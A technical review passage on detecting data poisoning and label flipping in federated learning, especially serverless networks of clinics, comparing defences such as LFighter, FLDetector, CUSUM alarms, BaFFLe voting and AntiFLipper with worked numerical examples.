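Checking only the norm can flag honest participants and miss attackers. In *FLDetector*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested this check on 300 simulated participants, 28 per cent of them attackers, with each participant holding one person's handwriting. When the attackers trimmed their updates to look ordinary, the check flagged 93 per cent of the honest participants and none of the attackers. In general, an attacker who knows the accepted range for any statistic can stay inside it. Staying inside it limits the harm a single update can do, but small changes in the same direction can add up over many rounds.

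Defences therefore mostly use these statistics as parts of larger systems. Sentinel, a defence for networks without a server, uses cosine similarity as a first filter, and the reputation systems RepuNet and PoCQ include such measurements in running scores.

### Why wrong labels show in the final layer

Label flipping hardly changes an update as a whole, but it changes one small part a great deal. The final layer of a classifier has one output per class. For each training example, the error at the output for class c is

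δ_c = p_c − y_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. The gradient for the weights leading into that output is, in the usual design, δ_c multiplied by the activations of the layer before.

For the earlier photograph of a cat, the model gives a probability of 0.90 for "cat", 0.02 for "truck" and 0.01 for each other class.

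| Output | Error with label "cat" | Error with label "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Truck | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| Each other class | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The flip reverses the sign of the errors at two outputs and makes them far larger, while the other eight do not change. As training goes on, the errors on correctly labelled photographs shrink, but the flipped label keeps producing a large error because honest participants keep training the model to recognise this as a cat.

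Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, measured how label flipping changes an update by having one participant train a model of about 11 million parameters twice, first on clean data and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The two whole updates were almost the same size and pointed only 0.41 degrees apart, a difference no cosine check would notice. In the final layer the angle was 69 degrees, and for the "cat" and "dog" parameters alone it was 115 degrees. The whole update was nearly 5,000 times the size of its final-layer part, which is why the large difference in that layer barely affected the overall angle.

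### Clustering the final layer

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin et al., 2020) describes an early method of this kind. Over many rounds, the server extracts the parameters for the class under suspicion from every update. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to plot each update as a point in two dimensions. Participants who flipped labels formed a visibly separate group even when they were only 2 per cent of the total. If no particular class is under suspicion, the server repeats the analysis for each one.

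The same study shows that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack. When 40 per cent of participants flipped the labels on one class of photographs, the model stopped recognising that class altogether, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent.

Jebreel and colleagues' method, LFighter, replaces the plot with an automatic decision:

1. Add up the size of the final-layer gradients for each class over all participants, and pick the two classes with the highest totals.
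2. Take only the parameters for those two classes from each update.
3. Split the participants into two clusters with k-means.
4. Give each cluster a score, which is its share of the participants multiplied by its spread. The spread is the average, over its members, of the widest angle between that member and any other.
5. Leave the cluster with the lower score out of the merge.

Suppose 14 honest participants have a spread of 80 degrees and 6 attackers have a spread of 30. The scores are 0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the method excludes the attackers. With ten of each, the scores would be 40 and 15, and the method would still pick the honest cluster, because attackers who share a goal send more similar updates than honest participants do.

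In a test with 20 participants and evenly distributed photographs, LFighter removed every attacker and kept every honest participant, even when half the participants were attackers. When the distribution was moderately skewed, it still protected the attacked class, while the rival defences got worse. These 2022 results come from LFighter's own designers and cover only label flipping. The designers left backdoors for later work.

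The five steps also discard one of the two clusters even when nobody is attacking, because they lack the second test that activation clustering needs. When Jebreel and colleagues ran the method without attackers, this did little harm to the model, since the other participants' updates were enough to train on. Discarding a cluster by mistake would matter much more if clinics used the result to expel members.

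### Learning what a normal update looks like

An autoencoder can learn the usual pattern of updates, just as it can learn the usual pattern of X-rays. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained one on updates that a server had collected earlier. To keep it small, they fed it only 3,000 numbers, drawn at random from one layer of each update. The output is a reconstruction error, which the server converts into an anomaly score of

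A = (1 + error) / (1 + smallest error in the round)

The server can exclude participants whose score is above the round's average, or it can keep everyone and divide each participant's usual weight by the square of their score (A²). A participant with a score of 3 then counts for a ninth as much as one with a score of 1 and the same amount of data.

In each round of the test, 20 participants trained a model, each using one writer's handwriting samples. Thirty per cent of participants reversed their parameters, added noise or trained in the wrong direction. Excluding participants with above-average scores gave almost the same accuracy as training with no attackers. But unless all scores are equal, at least one is above average, so this rule, too, excludes honest participants when there is no attack.

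A follow-up, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020), used a variational autoencoder, which learns a range of plausible compressed versions of each update instead of a single one. Zhang and colleagues later retested it under favourable conditions, training it on updates produced from the participants' combined data, which no real server would have. On the handwriting task it still missed 99 per cent of attackers in one setting and all of them in others. In some cases it caught every attacker but also flagged over 40 per cent of honest participants. The early results evidently depended on crude attacks, whose updates look nothing like those in the training set.

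More recent work combines a summary of the updates with other evidence. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) reduces each update to five numbers with PCA and looks for outliers, and also considers the loss on a test dataset and the size of the gradient. With 48 per cent of 20 participants flipping labels, accuracy was 92.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for ordinary averaging. The test was easy, with unskewed data on handwritten digits and only three rounds. The formula also assumes that attackers' gradients are small and gives more trust to larger ones, so tripling an update would raise that part of its score.

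### Predicting a participant's next update

FLDetector compares each participant with its own past. The server predicts what the participant should send next:

predicted update = last update + H × (current shared model − previous shared model)

H estimates the loss's curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server calculates H from the previous ten rounds. Suppose a model has one parameter, a participant last sent a gradient of 4, the curvature is 2 and the shared model's parameter has since changed by −0.5. The server then predicts a gradient of 4 + 2 × (−0.5) = 3. A participant that trains on its data should send a gradient close to 3, while one that makes up its updates probably will not.

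A participant's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, divided by the total distance for all participants and averaged over ten rounds. The server first tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they don't, it concludes that there is no attack, which LFighter cannot do. If they do, it splits the participants into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

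On the handwriting task, FLDetector caught every attacker in all 16 combinations of attack and merging rule, and flagged between 0 and 20 per cent of honest participants. On CIFAR-10, an attack meant to ruin the model cut its accuracy from 65.8 to 27.8 per cent, and removing the flagged participants restored it to 65.9 per cent. When attackers started in round 50 of a simpler task, FLDetector detected them by about round 60.

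Later tests were less favourable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector could not identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributed this to skewed data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest participants, particularly when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to ruin the model. Researchers still use participants' histories. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, treats successive models as a time series, and *SecureAFL* (2026) estimates a separate curvature for each participant in systems where participants report at different times.

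The formula also gives no reason to flag a participant that trains faithfully on bad data, and better estimates of curvature would not change that. FLDetector can find a participant that fabricates updates because the formula tests whether each participant is following the training procedure. Clinic 3 is following it, but with labels that are wrong in the same way every round, so its updates are as consistent as anyone's.

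### Auditing a model's internal activity

The methods described so far compare an update with other updates. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022, revised 2025), Raza, Li and colleagues instead compare it with a model trained on trusted public data. Strictly speaking, this is a performance check because it runs the model on examples, but it examines the model's internal activity rather than its accuracy.

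A trusted party first trains a reference model on one part of the public data and keeps the rest for testing. For each example, it records the input, the activations of the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image or signal for patterns) and the probability of the correct class. It then trains an auditor, a one-class support vector machine, on these records to learn a boundary around normal ones. When an update arrives, the party loads its parameters into the same network, runs the test data through it and calculates the share of the resulting records that fall outside the boundary.

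Some fall outside even for the reference model, so the threshold allows for that. On heartbeat recordings, 15 per cent of the reference model's records on new data were outside. This share differed by 10 points from the share on its training data, so the threshold was 15 + 10 = 25 per cent. The results for two honest devices and one attacker were:

| Task | Threshold | Honest devices | Attacker |
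|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, five classes | 25% | 9.7 to 22.1% | 47.7 to 100% |
| Physical activities, 14 classes | 30% | 10.0 to 23.5% | 81.2 to 100% |

The auditor caught all eight types of attack in both tasks with no false alarms. The lowest attacker score came from swapping the labels of two heartbeat classes. However, three devices is a very small sample, and one honest device came within three points of the threshold even though it had too few examples in only one class. Raza and colleagues also expect the method to miss small amounts of poisoning and attackers who design their updates to evade it.

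Clinics without a server could each run such an auditor on the same public collection of chest X-rays. They would need to agree that the collection is sound, and it would have to include every kind of case that matters. Networks that start from different random parameters can learn the same features in different parts of the network, so the reference model should probably start from the same parameters as the clinics' models. Clinic 7's backdoor would likely pass the audit, because none of the public X-rays has a white square in the corner.

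### False alarms from skewed data

Clinic 9, the lung centre, has almost no X-rays labelled "clear". The error at an output is negative only for examples with that label, so nearly all of clinic 9's errors at the "clear" output are positive. A clinic that relabelled its healthy X-rays as "pneumonia" would show the same pattern. As the model improves, the dishonest clinic's errors on those X-rays should become larger than clinic 9's errors, because a good model gives healthy lungs a high probability of being clear and diseased lungs a low one. Early in training, when the model gives every X-ray roughly even odds, the two clinics would look much alike.

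Jebreel and colleagues saw this when they gave each of 100 participants examples of only one digit. Four participants relabelled their sevens as ones, and their updates were close to those of honest participants who held only ones. LFighter has a separate procedure for such extreme skew. It allows any number of clusters, looks for two dominated by the same class, and discards the smaller. This worked without false alarms in the test, but it relies on honest participants with ones outnumbering the attackers imitating them. In a small network, the honest group could easily be the smaller one and be discarded.

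Honest participants can also look suspicious because their updates are too similar. FoolsGold, a defence against Sybil attacks, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that one attacker controls them. When Jebreel and colleagues ran it on unskewed handwritten digits, the honest updates were so alike that it penalised them, and the attack success rate came close to 100 per cent. Choosing whether to treat similarity or difference as the warning sign therefore requires knowing roughly how skewed the network's data are.

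### Comparing updates without a server

A server knows which model each participant started from, because it sent that model out. Subtracting it from the returned model gives the update. In a decentralised network, clinic 6 starts from its own merge, which clinic 5 has not seen. Clinic 5 can only compare the finished models:

model 6 − model 5 = (start 6 − start 5) + (update 6 − update 5)

Suppose clinic 5 starts at (100, 100), clinic 6 starts at (106, 98), and both make the update (3, 4). Their models end up 6.3 apart even though their updates were identical. Cosine similarity between models can instead make opposite updates look alike. If both clinics start at (100, 100) and clinic 6 reverses its update, the models are (103, 104) and (97, 96), and their cosine similarity is above 0.999 because the shared starting point is much larger than the updates.

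The distances between honest participants' models also build up over time. In the ten-clinic network, each merge leaves at most 65 per cent of the disagreement between models, and the next round of training adds more. If training adds the same amount every round, the total can settle at up to 2.9 times that amount, which is 1 / (1 − 0.65). If each clinic had only one neighbour on either side, the limit would be 7.7 times. With a server, all participants restart from the same model each round, so the disagreement stays at one round's amount. A threshold tuned on a system with a server would therefore raise many more false alarms in a sparse network.

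FLDetector's prediction and LFighter's gradients both need the starting model. A neighbour could send it with the trained model, but this would double the traffic, and a dishonest neighbour could send a false starting model to make its update look normal.

Each node also has few models to compare. Clinic 5 has four neighbours, two of them bad, and clustering five models (its own included) gives little basis for deciding which group is normal. A node can have two bad neighbours even when attackers are rare. In a large network where each node has four random neighbours, about 5 per cent of nodes have at least two bad neighbours if 10 per cent of participants are bad, and about 18 per cent do if 20 per cent are bad. In both cases, a server that saw every update would have a clear honest majority to compare against. Raza and colleagues' auditor avoids these difficulties because it can judge one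 model by itself.

### When privacy protection hides the evidence

Participants may add random noise to their models before sending them to protect their data, but the noise also hides the differences that a detector looks for. Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, tested this in a serverless network of 20 nodes, two of which were malicious. Each node flagged neighbours whose messages were unusually far from the median of all its neighbours' messages, and acted on the majority result over several rounds.

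False alarms were rare with little noise and no attack, but they rose quickly as the noise increased. With the strongest noise, accuracy on handwritten digits was 92.2 per cent both without an attack and under four of the five attacks. With no noise and no attack, it was 94.3 per cent. Noise that strong should have ruined any merged model, so the nodes had probably all excluded one another and were training alone. With weak noise, the detector often missed nodes that reversed their updates or flipped labels, though accuracy without noise stayed above 93 per cent under both attacks.

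Palanciyan also derives a limit that applies to any detector. Suppose a message may reveal at most δ bits of information about the sender's private gradient. If the noise is Gaussian, this requires

noise variance ≥ gradient variance / (2^(2δ) − 1)

The message then also reveals at most δ bits about whether the sender is honest, because honesty affects the message only through the gradient. Fano's inequality uses this limit to give a minimum error rate for any detector. When honest and malicious senders are equally likely, random guessing is wrong 50 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.5, the noise needs the same variance as the gradient, and every detector is wrong at least 11 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.1, the noise needs 6.7 times the gradient's variance, and the minimum error rate is 32 per cent.

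The limit applies to one message from a sender that adds the agreed noise. An attacker that sends much more variable updates is easier to detect. A node that watches a neighbour for many rounds gathers more evidence, although it may also learn more about the neighbour's data.

Under secure aggregation, a node receives only the sum of the updates. If three updates add up to (3, 4), they could be three small honest updates, or two copies of (3, 4) and one of (−3, −4). Kavuri and colleagues point to ELSA, which protects updates but still allows detection by dividing the work between two servers that do not collude. A network without servers would have to find two participants that everyone trusts to take the servers' place.

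Some networks send only a fragment of the model in each message, to save traffic or reveal less. A random tenth of a large model is still enough to estimate its distance from the receiver's own model. Comparing neighbours with each other is harder, because two random tenths share only about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. If the fragments are whole layers sent in turn, the final layer of a ten-layer model arrives once every ten rounds, and a neighbour that flips labels between those arrivals leaves little trace in what it sends.

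## Tracking a model's accuracy on each participant's own data

A clinic can test its own model on its validation data after every merge, even when noise, secure aggregation or partial messages hide what a neighbour sent. If the model's accuracy drops after a merge, one of the merged models may be the cause.

### What a clinic should measure

A clinic should record the loss as well as the accuracy, because the loss changes sooner. Suppose the probability the model assigns to the right answer on a pneumonia X-ray falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The model still gets the X-ray right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that X-ray rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

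It should also record the accuracy for each class, because an average can hide a model's failure on one class. An attacker's model may even have a good average accuracy. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) points out that an attacker with more data than its neighbours can train a model that is more accurate on every class it doesn't attack, which offsets the lower accuracy on the class it does.

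Skewed data limit these measurements. If clinic 9, the lung centre, has only four "clear" X-rays in its validation data, the model's accuracy on that class can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so the clinic could easily miss an attack on that class.

The validation labels also have to be correct. At clinic 3, the faulty export software scrambles the validation labels along with the training labels. Each merge with honest neighbours makes the model more confident in the true diagnoses, which raises its loss on the scrambled labels. To clinic 3, its neighbours would seem to be damaging the model. A clinic should have a radiologist check its validation labels.

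Scores fluctuate even when every participant is honest. In *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), nodes in a ring trained a model on tissue images for five rounds. The share of images on which the nodes' models disagreed fell from 38.7 to 16.1 per cent, but the validation score didn't rise steadily, and the best model came from the fourth round. Raising an alarm at every drop would therefore produce too many false alarms to be useful.

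### An alarm that adds up small rises

A simple alarm sounds when one reading crosses a limit. If the limit is high enough to ignore ordinary fluctuations, the alarm will usually miss a small rise that lasts for many rounds. A cumulative-sum alarm (CUSUM), which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up the small rises:

new sum = max(0, old sum + loss − baseline − allowance)

The baseline is the usual loss, and the allowance is a small rise that the clinic ignores. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds the chosen alarm level. Suppose clinic 5 has a baseline of 0.40, an allowance of 0.02 and an alarm level of 0.10.

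| Round | Loss | Loss − baseline − allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The alarm sounds in round 4. The loss would never have crossed a simple limit of 0.50. The sum rose above zero in round 2, which suggests the trouble began then. To estimate the new average loss, the clinic can divide the sum by the number of rounds it has been above zero, then add the baseline and the allowance: 0.15/3 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.47.

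The usual advice is to set the allowance to half the rise that the clinic wants to catch quickly, so 0.02 suits a rise of 0.04. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares a cumulative-sum alarm with a simple limit of three standard deviations. The allowance is half a standard deviation and the alarm level is five. The average number of readings before an alarm is:

| Shift in the average | Simple limit | Cumulative sum |
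|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly slower, so a clinic could run both. If all ten clinics did so with these settings, the cumulative sums alone would produce a false alarm somewhere in the network about every 47 rounds. These figures assume that readings vary independently around a known average. Readings taken during training don't meet this assumption, because each round's model closely resembles the last and the loss falls as the model learns.

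The baseline is hard to set because the loss falls during training. If the clinic fixes the baseline early, the loss soon drops well below it, and an attacker can do a lot of damage before the loss rises back to that level. If the baseline follows the recent average, an attacker can raise the loss slowly enough that the baseline rises with it. Even with a perfect baseline, an attacker who knows the allowance can keep the loss 0.02 too high indefinitely without being detected.

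The best evidence for these alarms comes from hospitals that monitor finished models. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tracked how often a breast-cancer detector gave a negative result. After a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the alarm sounded within five days on average, and false alarms were 293 days apart. Tracking negative results requires no labels, which would help a clinic that has few.

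A change in the patients can also set off an alarm. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, allowed for this when they monitored two commercial chest X-ray products at British hospitals. They estimated each patient's probability p of a positive result from age and sex. To test whether the odds of a positive result had doubled, such a sum adds log(2/(1 + p)) for each positive result and log(1/(1 + p)) for each negative one. A positive result adds 0.43 for a patient with p = 0.3 but only 0.11 for a patient with p = 0.8, because it was already likely. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 stable sequences and set the alarm level so that about 5 per cent of them crossed it. They detected few changes in the products' results.

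*Modular Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, also suggests using cumulative sums to monitor parameters and data distributions. Whatever the clinic monitors, an alarm doesn't identify the participant responsible. *VALID* (2024), a method for learning without a server, has the same limit by design. It aims for each honest node either to learn almost the same model as it would have without attackers, or to signal that an attacker is present. For hospitals, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* similarly recommends that staff investigate the root cause of an alarm before deciding what to correct.

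### Repeating the merge without each neighbour

To find the cause, clinic 5 can go back to round 2, when the sum left zero, and repeat that merge four times, leaving out a different neighbour each time. It gives the remaining models equal weight and measures the loss on its validation data. The results might be:

| Merge | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four neighbours | 0.46 | |
| Without clinic 3 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
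| Without clinic 4 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Without clinic 6 | 0.48 | +0.02 |
| Without clinic 7 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Clinic 3 is the likely cause. Clinic 7 escapes notice because its backdoor has no effect on X-rays without the white square.

*Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses the same test in a system with a server. If removing a participant doesn't raise the loss, it treats that participant as redundant or potentially harmful, and greatly reduces its weight rather than removing it. This caution makes sense because the test measures whether a model is useful to the tester, and an honest participant's model may not be. Clinic 9's model tends to predict "pneumonia", so its neighbour clinic 10 might get a lower loss without it. An honest clinic whose data closely resemble another neighbour's would also score about zero.

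A clinic with more neighbours needs more computation and storage. With four neighbours and 200 validation X-rays, clinic 5 has to run a model on an X-ray 1,000 times, which is much less work than a round of training on several thousand X-rays. It also has to store the models it received. For ResNet-18, a common image network of about 45 megabytes, four models take up 180 megabytes per round, or 1.8 gigabytes for ten rounds.

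Tracking accuracy is harder for a server with thousands of participants. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) describes testing every participant in every round as infeasible for a server. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that removing updates according to their effect on accuracy worked about as well as Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its peers, but Krum required much less computation and no test data.

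Averaging also weakens the signal. If M is the average of n models with equal weights, removing model j gives

merge without j = M + (M − model j) / (n − 1)

At clinic 5, n is 5, so removing clinic 3 moves the merged model by a quarter of the gap between M and clinic 3's model. With 100 participants, it would move by about a hundredth of the gap, and the change in loss could easily be hidden by ordinary fluctuations. Tracing by this method should therefore work better in a sparse network than on a server with many participants. The shift also depends on how much weight each model gets. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025) describes a serverless merge that weights each model by the size of its dataset, so leaving out a participant with little data would barely change the merged model.

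The signal also weakens in later rounds. If clinic 5 leaves out clinic 3 in a later round, it still receives some of the damage through clinic 4. In *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning*, a participant with all its labels flipped stood out clearly in the second round, but less and less afterwards as averaging made the models more alike. Clinic 5 should therefore repeat the merge from round 2 rather than round 4.

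Leaving out one neighbour at a time can fail to expose two bad ones. If clinics 3 and 7 both sent damaged models, leaving out either would still leave the other in the merge. Clinic 5 could instead test every combination of its four neighbours, which takes only 16 merges, but with 20 neighbours it would take over a million. The Shapley value summarises these tests by averaging how much the result improves when a participant is added to each possible combination of the others.

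Neither leave-one-out scores nor Shapley values are reliable, even against crude attacks. In *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024), one participant multiplied its parameters by a factor such as ten. With ordinary averaging, leave-one-out scores didn't reveal the attacker, and its Shapley value was only slightly lower than the others'. This may be because multiplying all of a network's parameters mostly makes it more confident without changing which class it ranks first, so accuracy would hardly change, although the loss might.

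### Voting on a new model

A single clinic has few validation examples, and an attacker may be able to guess what they look like. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, therefore had many participants test each new model on their own private data. The system has a server, and each round works as follows:

1. The server merges the updates and sends the new model to ten randomly chosen participants, together with the last 21 models it accepted.
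2. For each class, each participant measures how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates.
3. The participant calculates how much each error rate changed from one model to the next.
4. It votes to reject the new model if the latest changes are unlike the earlier ones. To decide, it uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with the points closest to it.
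5. If at least five participants vote to reject, the server discards the new model and keeps the old one.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on photographs, with an attacker who made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voters had such photographs, but they still caught every attack, because planting the backdoor so suddenly also changed the model's error rates on ordinary photographs. The voters wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models. When the server alone tested the models, using its own small dataset, it also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean models.

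Some attackers adjusted their updates until the model passed the test on their own data. When the server checked alone, it missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings. When participants voted, they missed one in nine in one setting and none in the other two, probably because the attackers couldn't know what was in the voters' data.

The method depends heavily on the number of past models it uses. In a handwriting task, it caught every attack when its history was based on 20 changes and none when it was based on ten. The method also needs a fairly stable model, because honest updates change the error rates a lot early in training. Andreina and colleagues waited about 500 rounds before switching it on. In the photograph model, backdoors that attackers had planted earlier faded within a round. The main tests started with a model already trained for 10,000 clean rounds.

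Voters can also lie, so the honest voters who recognise a bad model must outnumber the malicious voters. In the hardest cases, up to half the voters misjudged a poisoned model, and at that error rate the method can tolerate three malicious voters out of ten.

BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because the participants test only the merged model. For the same reason, it can't identify who poisoned the model, so the server has to discard the honest updates from that round as well. Sending the history takes about 200 megabytes per voter, although compression could cut this to 20.

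Later systems changed how participants vote or what happens after the vote. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), participants compare the merged model's score on their own data with a threshold, which they can base on the previous round, and then take a majority vote. In *CELEST* (2022), a system for detecting cyberattacks, each participant measures how far its loss has risen above its lowest previous loss. If the lowest was 0.40 and the loss is now 0.48, the rise is 20 per cent. The server then evaluates the effect of each participant's earlier updates to trace the source of the rise.

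In a network without a server, a clinic could run BaFFLe's comparison on its own merged models without extra traffic, since it already has the earlier ones. Unless its neighbours also tested the model and voted, it would probably raise more false alarms, and its results would be closer to those of the server that tested alone.

### Comparing participants by their reported accuracy

Each participant can also run the shared model on its own data and report the accuracy. A model trained mostly on correct labels does badly on the data of a participant like clinic 3, where the labels are wrong.

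Early rules used the reports directly. *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) flags participants whose accuracy, overall or on any one class, falls too far below the average. *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning* (Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino, 2024) scores participants with the formula from the autoencoder defence of Li, Cheng and colleagues, but uses the loss instead of the reconstruction error. It excludes participants who score above the mean or median. In a test where two of ten participants had altered parameters, this raised accuracy on the most unevenly divided handwritten digits from 86.0 to 96.5 per cent. But like the autoencoder defence, it excludes honest participants even when nobody is attacking.

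In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) compare each participant's reported loss with its previous one. A sudden jump may indicate poisoning, and a high loss that hardly changes may indicate a free-rider. The server reduces the weight of flagged participants for several rounds, then restores it if they behave normally. With five participants, one of them malicious, final accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the defence. The attack consisted of reporting false losses, but ordinary averaging doesn't use reported losses, so the attacker must also have sent harmful updates for accuracy to fall to 41 per cent. An attacker that reported a smoothly falling loss would not be flagged.

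### Adjusting for the class mix

Honest participants can report very different accuracies if some classes are harder than others. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, correct for this by calculating what accuracy each participant should have:

residual = reported accuracy − Σ (share of class k in the participant's data × model's accuracy on class k)

Suppose the model gets 90 per cent of "pneumonia" X-rays right but only 50 per cent of "clear" ones. An honest clinic where 80 per cent of X-rays are clear should have an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A clinic with equal numbers of each should have 0.70. If the first clinic reports 0.58, its residual is zero, so that accuracy is no sign of misconduct.

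Suppose the first clinic swaps all its labels. Its data then appear to be 80 per cent pneumonia, so its expected accuracy rises to 0.82. The model's predictions match the swapped labels only when they are wrong. They are wrong for half of the X-rays that are really clear and a tenth of those that really show pneumonia, so the reported accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The residual is 0.42 − 0.82 = −0.40. If the clinic swapped only half its labels at random, the residual would be −0.20.

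In full, the method works like this:

1. Each participant reports how many examples of each class it has and how many of them the shared model got right. With ten classes, the report takes 84 bytes.
2. The server pools these counts to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, with more weight for participants it trusts.
3. It calculates every participant's residual.
4. It compares the direction of each participant's final-layer update with the median of all the updates. A participant that points in a very different direction gets the lowest residual of the round.
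5. Participants with below-average residuals lose trust, and those with above-average ones gain it. Trust carries over between rounds and sets each participant's weight in the merge.
6. A participant receives a flag if its trust is very low or it fails the direction test. The server excludes it after six flags, but never excludes more than 40 per cent of all participants.

The main test used CIFAR-10, with 20 participants and moderate skew. Eight of the participants were attackers, who swapped the labels of five pairs of classes. AntiFLipper reached 72.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 44.2 per cent for ordinary averaging. In all three runs, it found every attacker, by round 15 on average, and excluded no honest participants. The best rival, FLTrust, reached 69.2 per cent but rejected 44 per cent of honest participants. It compares updates with a model that the server trains on its own clean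 data. LFighter, which clusters final-layer updates, found only 46 per cent of the attackers.

AntiFLipper also found every attacker when the attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, though this took 39 rounds on average. Accuracy was lower with the attackers excluded (72.1 per cent) than with ordinary averaging (73.6 per cent), because excluding them also removed the three quarters of their data that was correctly labelled. Giving such participants less weight, or asking them to correct their labels, would probably be better than excluding them.

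### How honest participants get excluded one after another

When participants' data are strongly skewed, relying on raw accuracy reports can lead the server to exclude most honest participants. Rahman and colleagues ran the method without attackers and used the reported accuracies in place of the residuals. On average, the server excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest participants, and accuracy fell to 16.3 per cent. The server excluded none when it used the residuals.

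The exclusions built up round after round. Participants with many examples of the hard classes lose trust first. Once the server excludes them, more exclusions probably follow, because the model trains on fewer examples of those classes and gets worse at them. Other participants that hold those classes then report lower accuracy and lose trust too.

A limit on exclusions doesn't solve this. When Rahman and colleagues kept the raw reports but added the 40 per cent limit, the server excluded eight participants, the most it could, and accuracy was still only 16.8 per cent. The weights still came from the raw reports, so the remaining participants had badly distorted shares in the merge.

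The residual has a cost of its own under strong skew, and it fails there if attackers lie. Over three runs with 20 participants each, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Skew and attack | Attackers found | Accuracy with AntiFLipper | Accuracy with ordinary averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, labels flipped | 24 of 24 | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Moderate, labels flipped and false reports | 24 of 24 | 72.0% | 44.2% |
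| Strong, no attackers | none present | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| Strong, labels flipped | 23 of 24 | 49.1% | 43.8% |
| Strong, labels flipped and false reports | 1 of 24 | 43.1% | 43.8% |

With no attackers present, AntiFLipper lowered accuracy under strong skew by 3.3 percentage points, or by 5.4 compared with averaging that gives larger datasets more weight. It excluded no honest participants, so the loss must come mainly from the unequal trust weights. Accuracy under strong skew varied by about ten points between runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. The difference in the number of attackers detected, 23 versus 1, is too large to be chance.

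An attacker gives a false report by training on the flipped labels but testing the model on the original ones. In practice, this training makes the model slightly less accurate on the attacker's data. Without this effect, the false report would look like an honest one, and no test that used only reports could do better than guessing. Under moderate skew, the residual alone detected 62 per cent of the lying attackers because of this drop in accuracy, and the direction test detected the others.

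Both tests fail under strong skew. Honest updates point in such different directions that the attackers' updates no longer stand out. A few participants may also hold nearly all the examples of a class. If one attacker holds all of them, the estimated accuracy on that class comes entirely from its own report, and the residual is zero whatever it claims. Rahman and colleagues suggest leaving a participant's own report out of the estimate used to judge it. This would help when several participants hold examples of a class, but if only one does, there would be no other reports to compare with.

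### What neighbours would have to share

Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper only with a server, which sends everyone the same model, so this is an inference about how it might work without a server. The clinics can't compare accuracies measured on their own models, because those models differ. But clinic 5 already sends its trained model to clinics 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each of them could run that model on its own X-rays and return the counts for each class, which would take about 20 bytes for two classes. Clinic 5 could then add counts from its own validation data and calculate a residual for each neighbour.

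The traffic would hardly increase, but each clinic would have to test four models per round instead of one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, one test added 6.8 per cent to a participant's training time, so four would add about 27 per cent. The direction test would also need each neighbour's starting model, as LFighter would.

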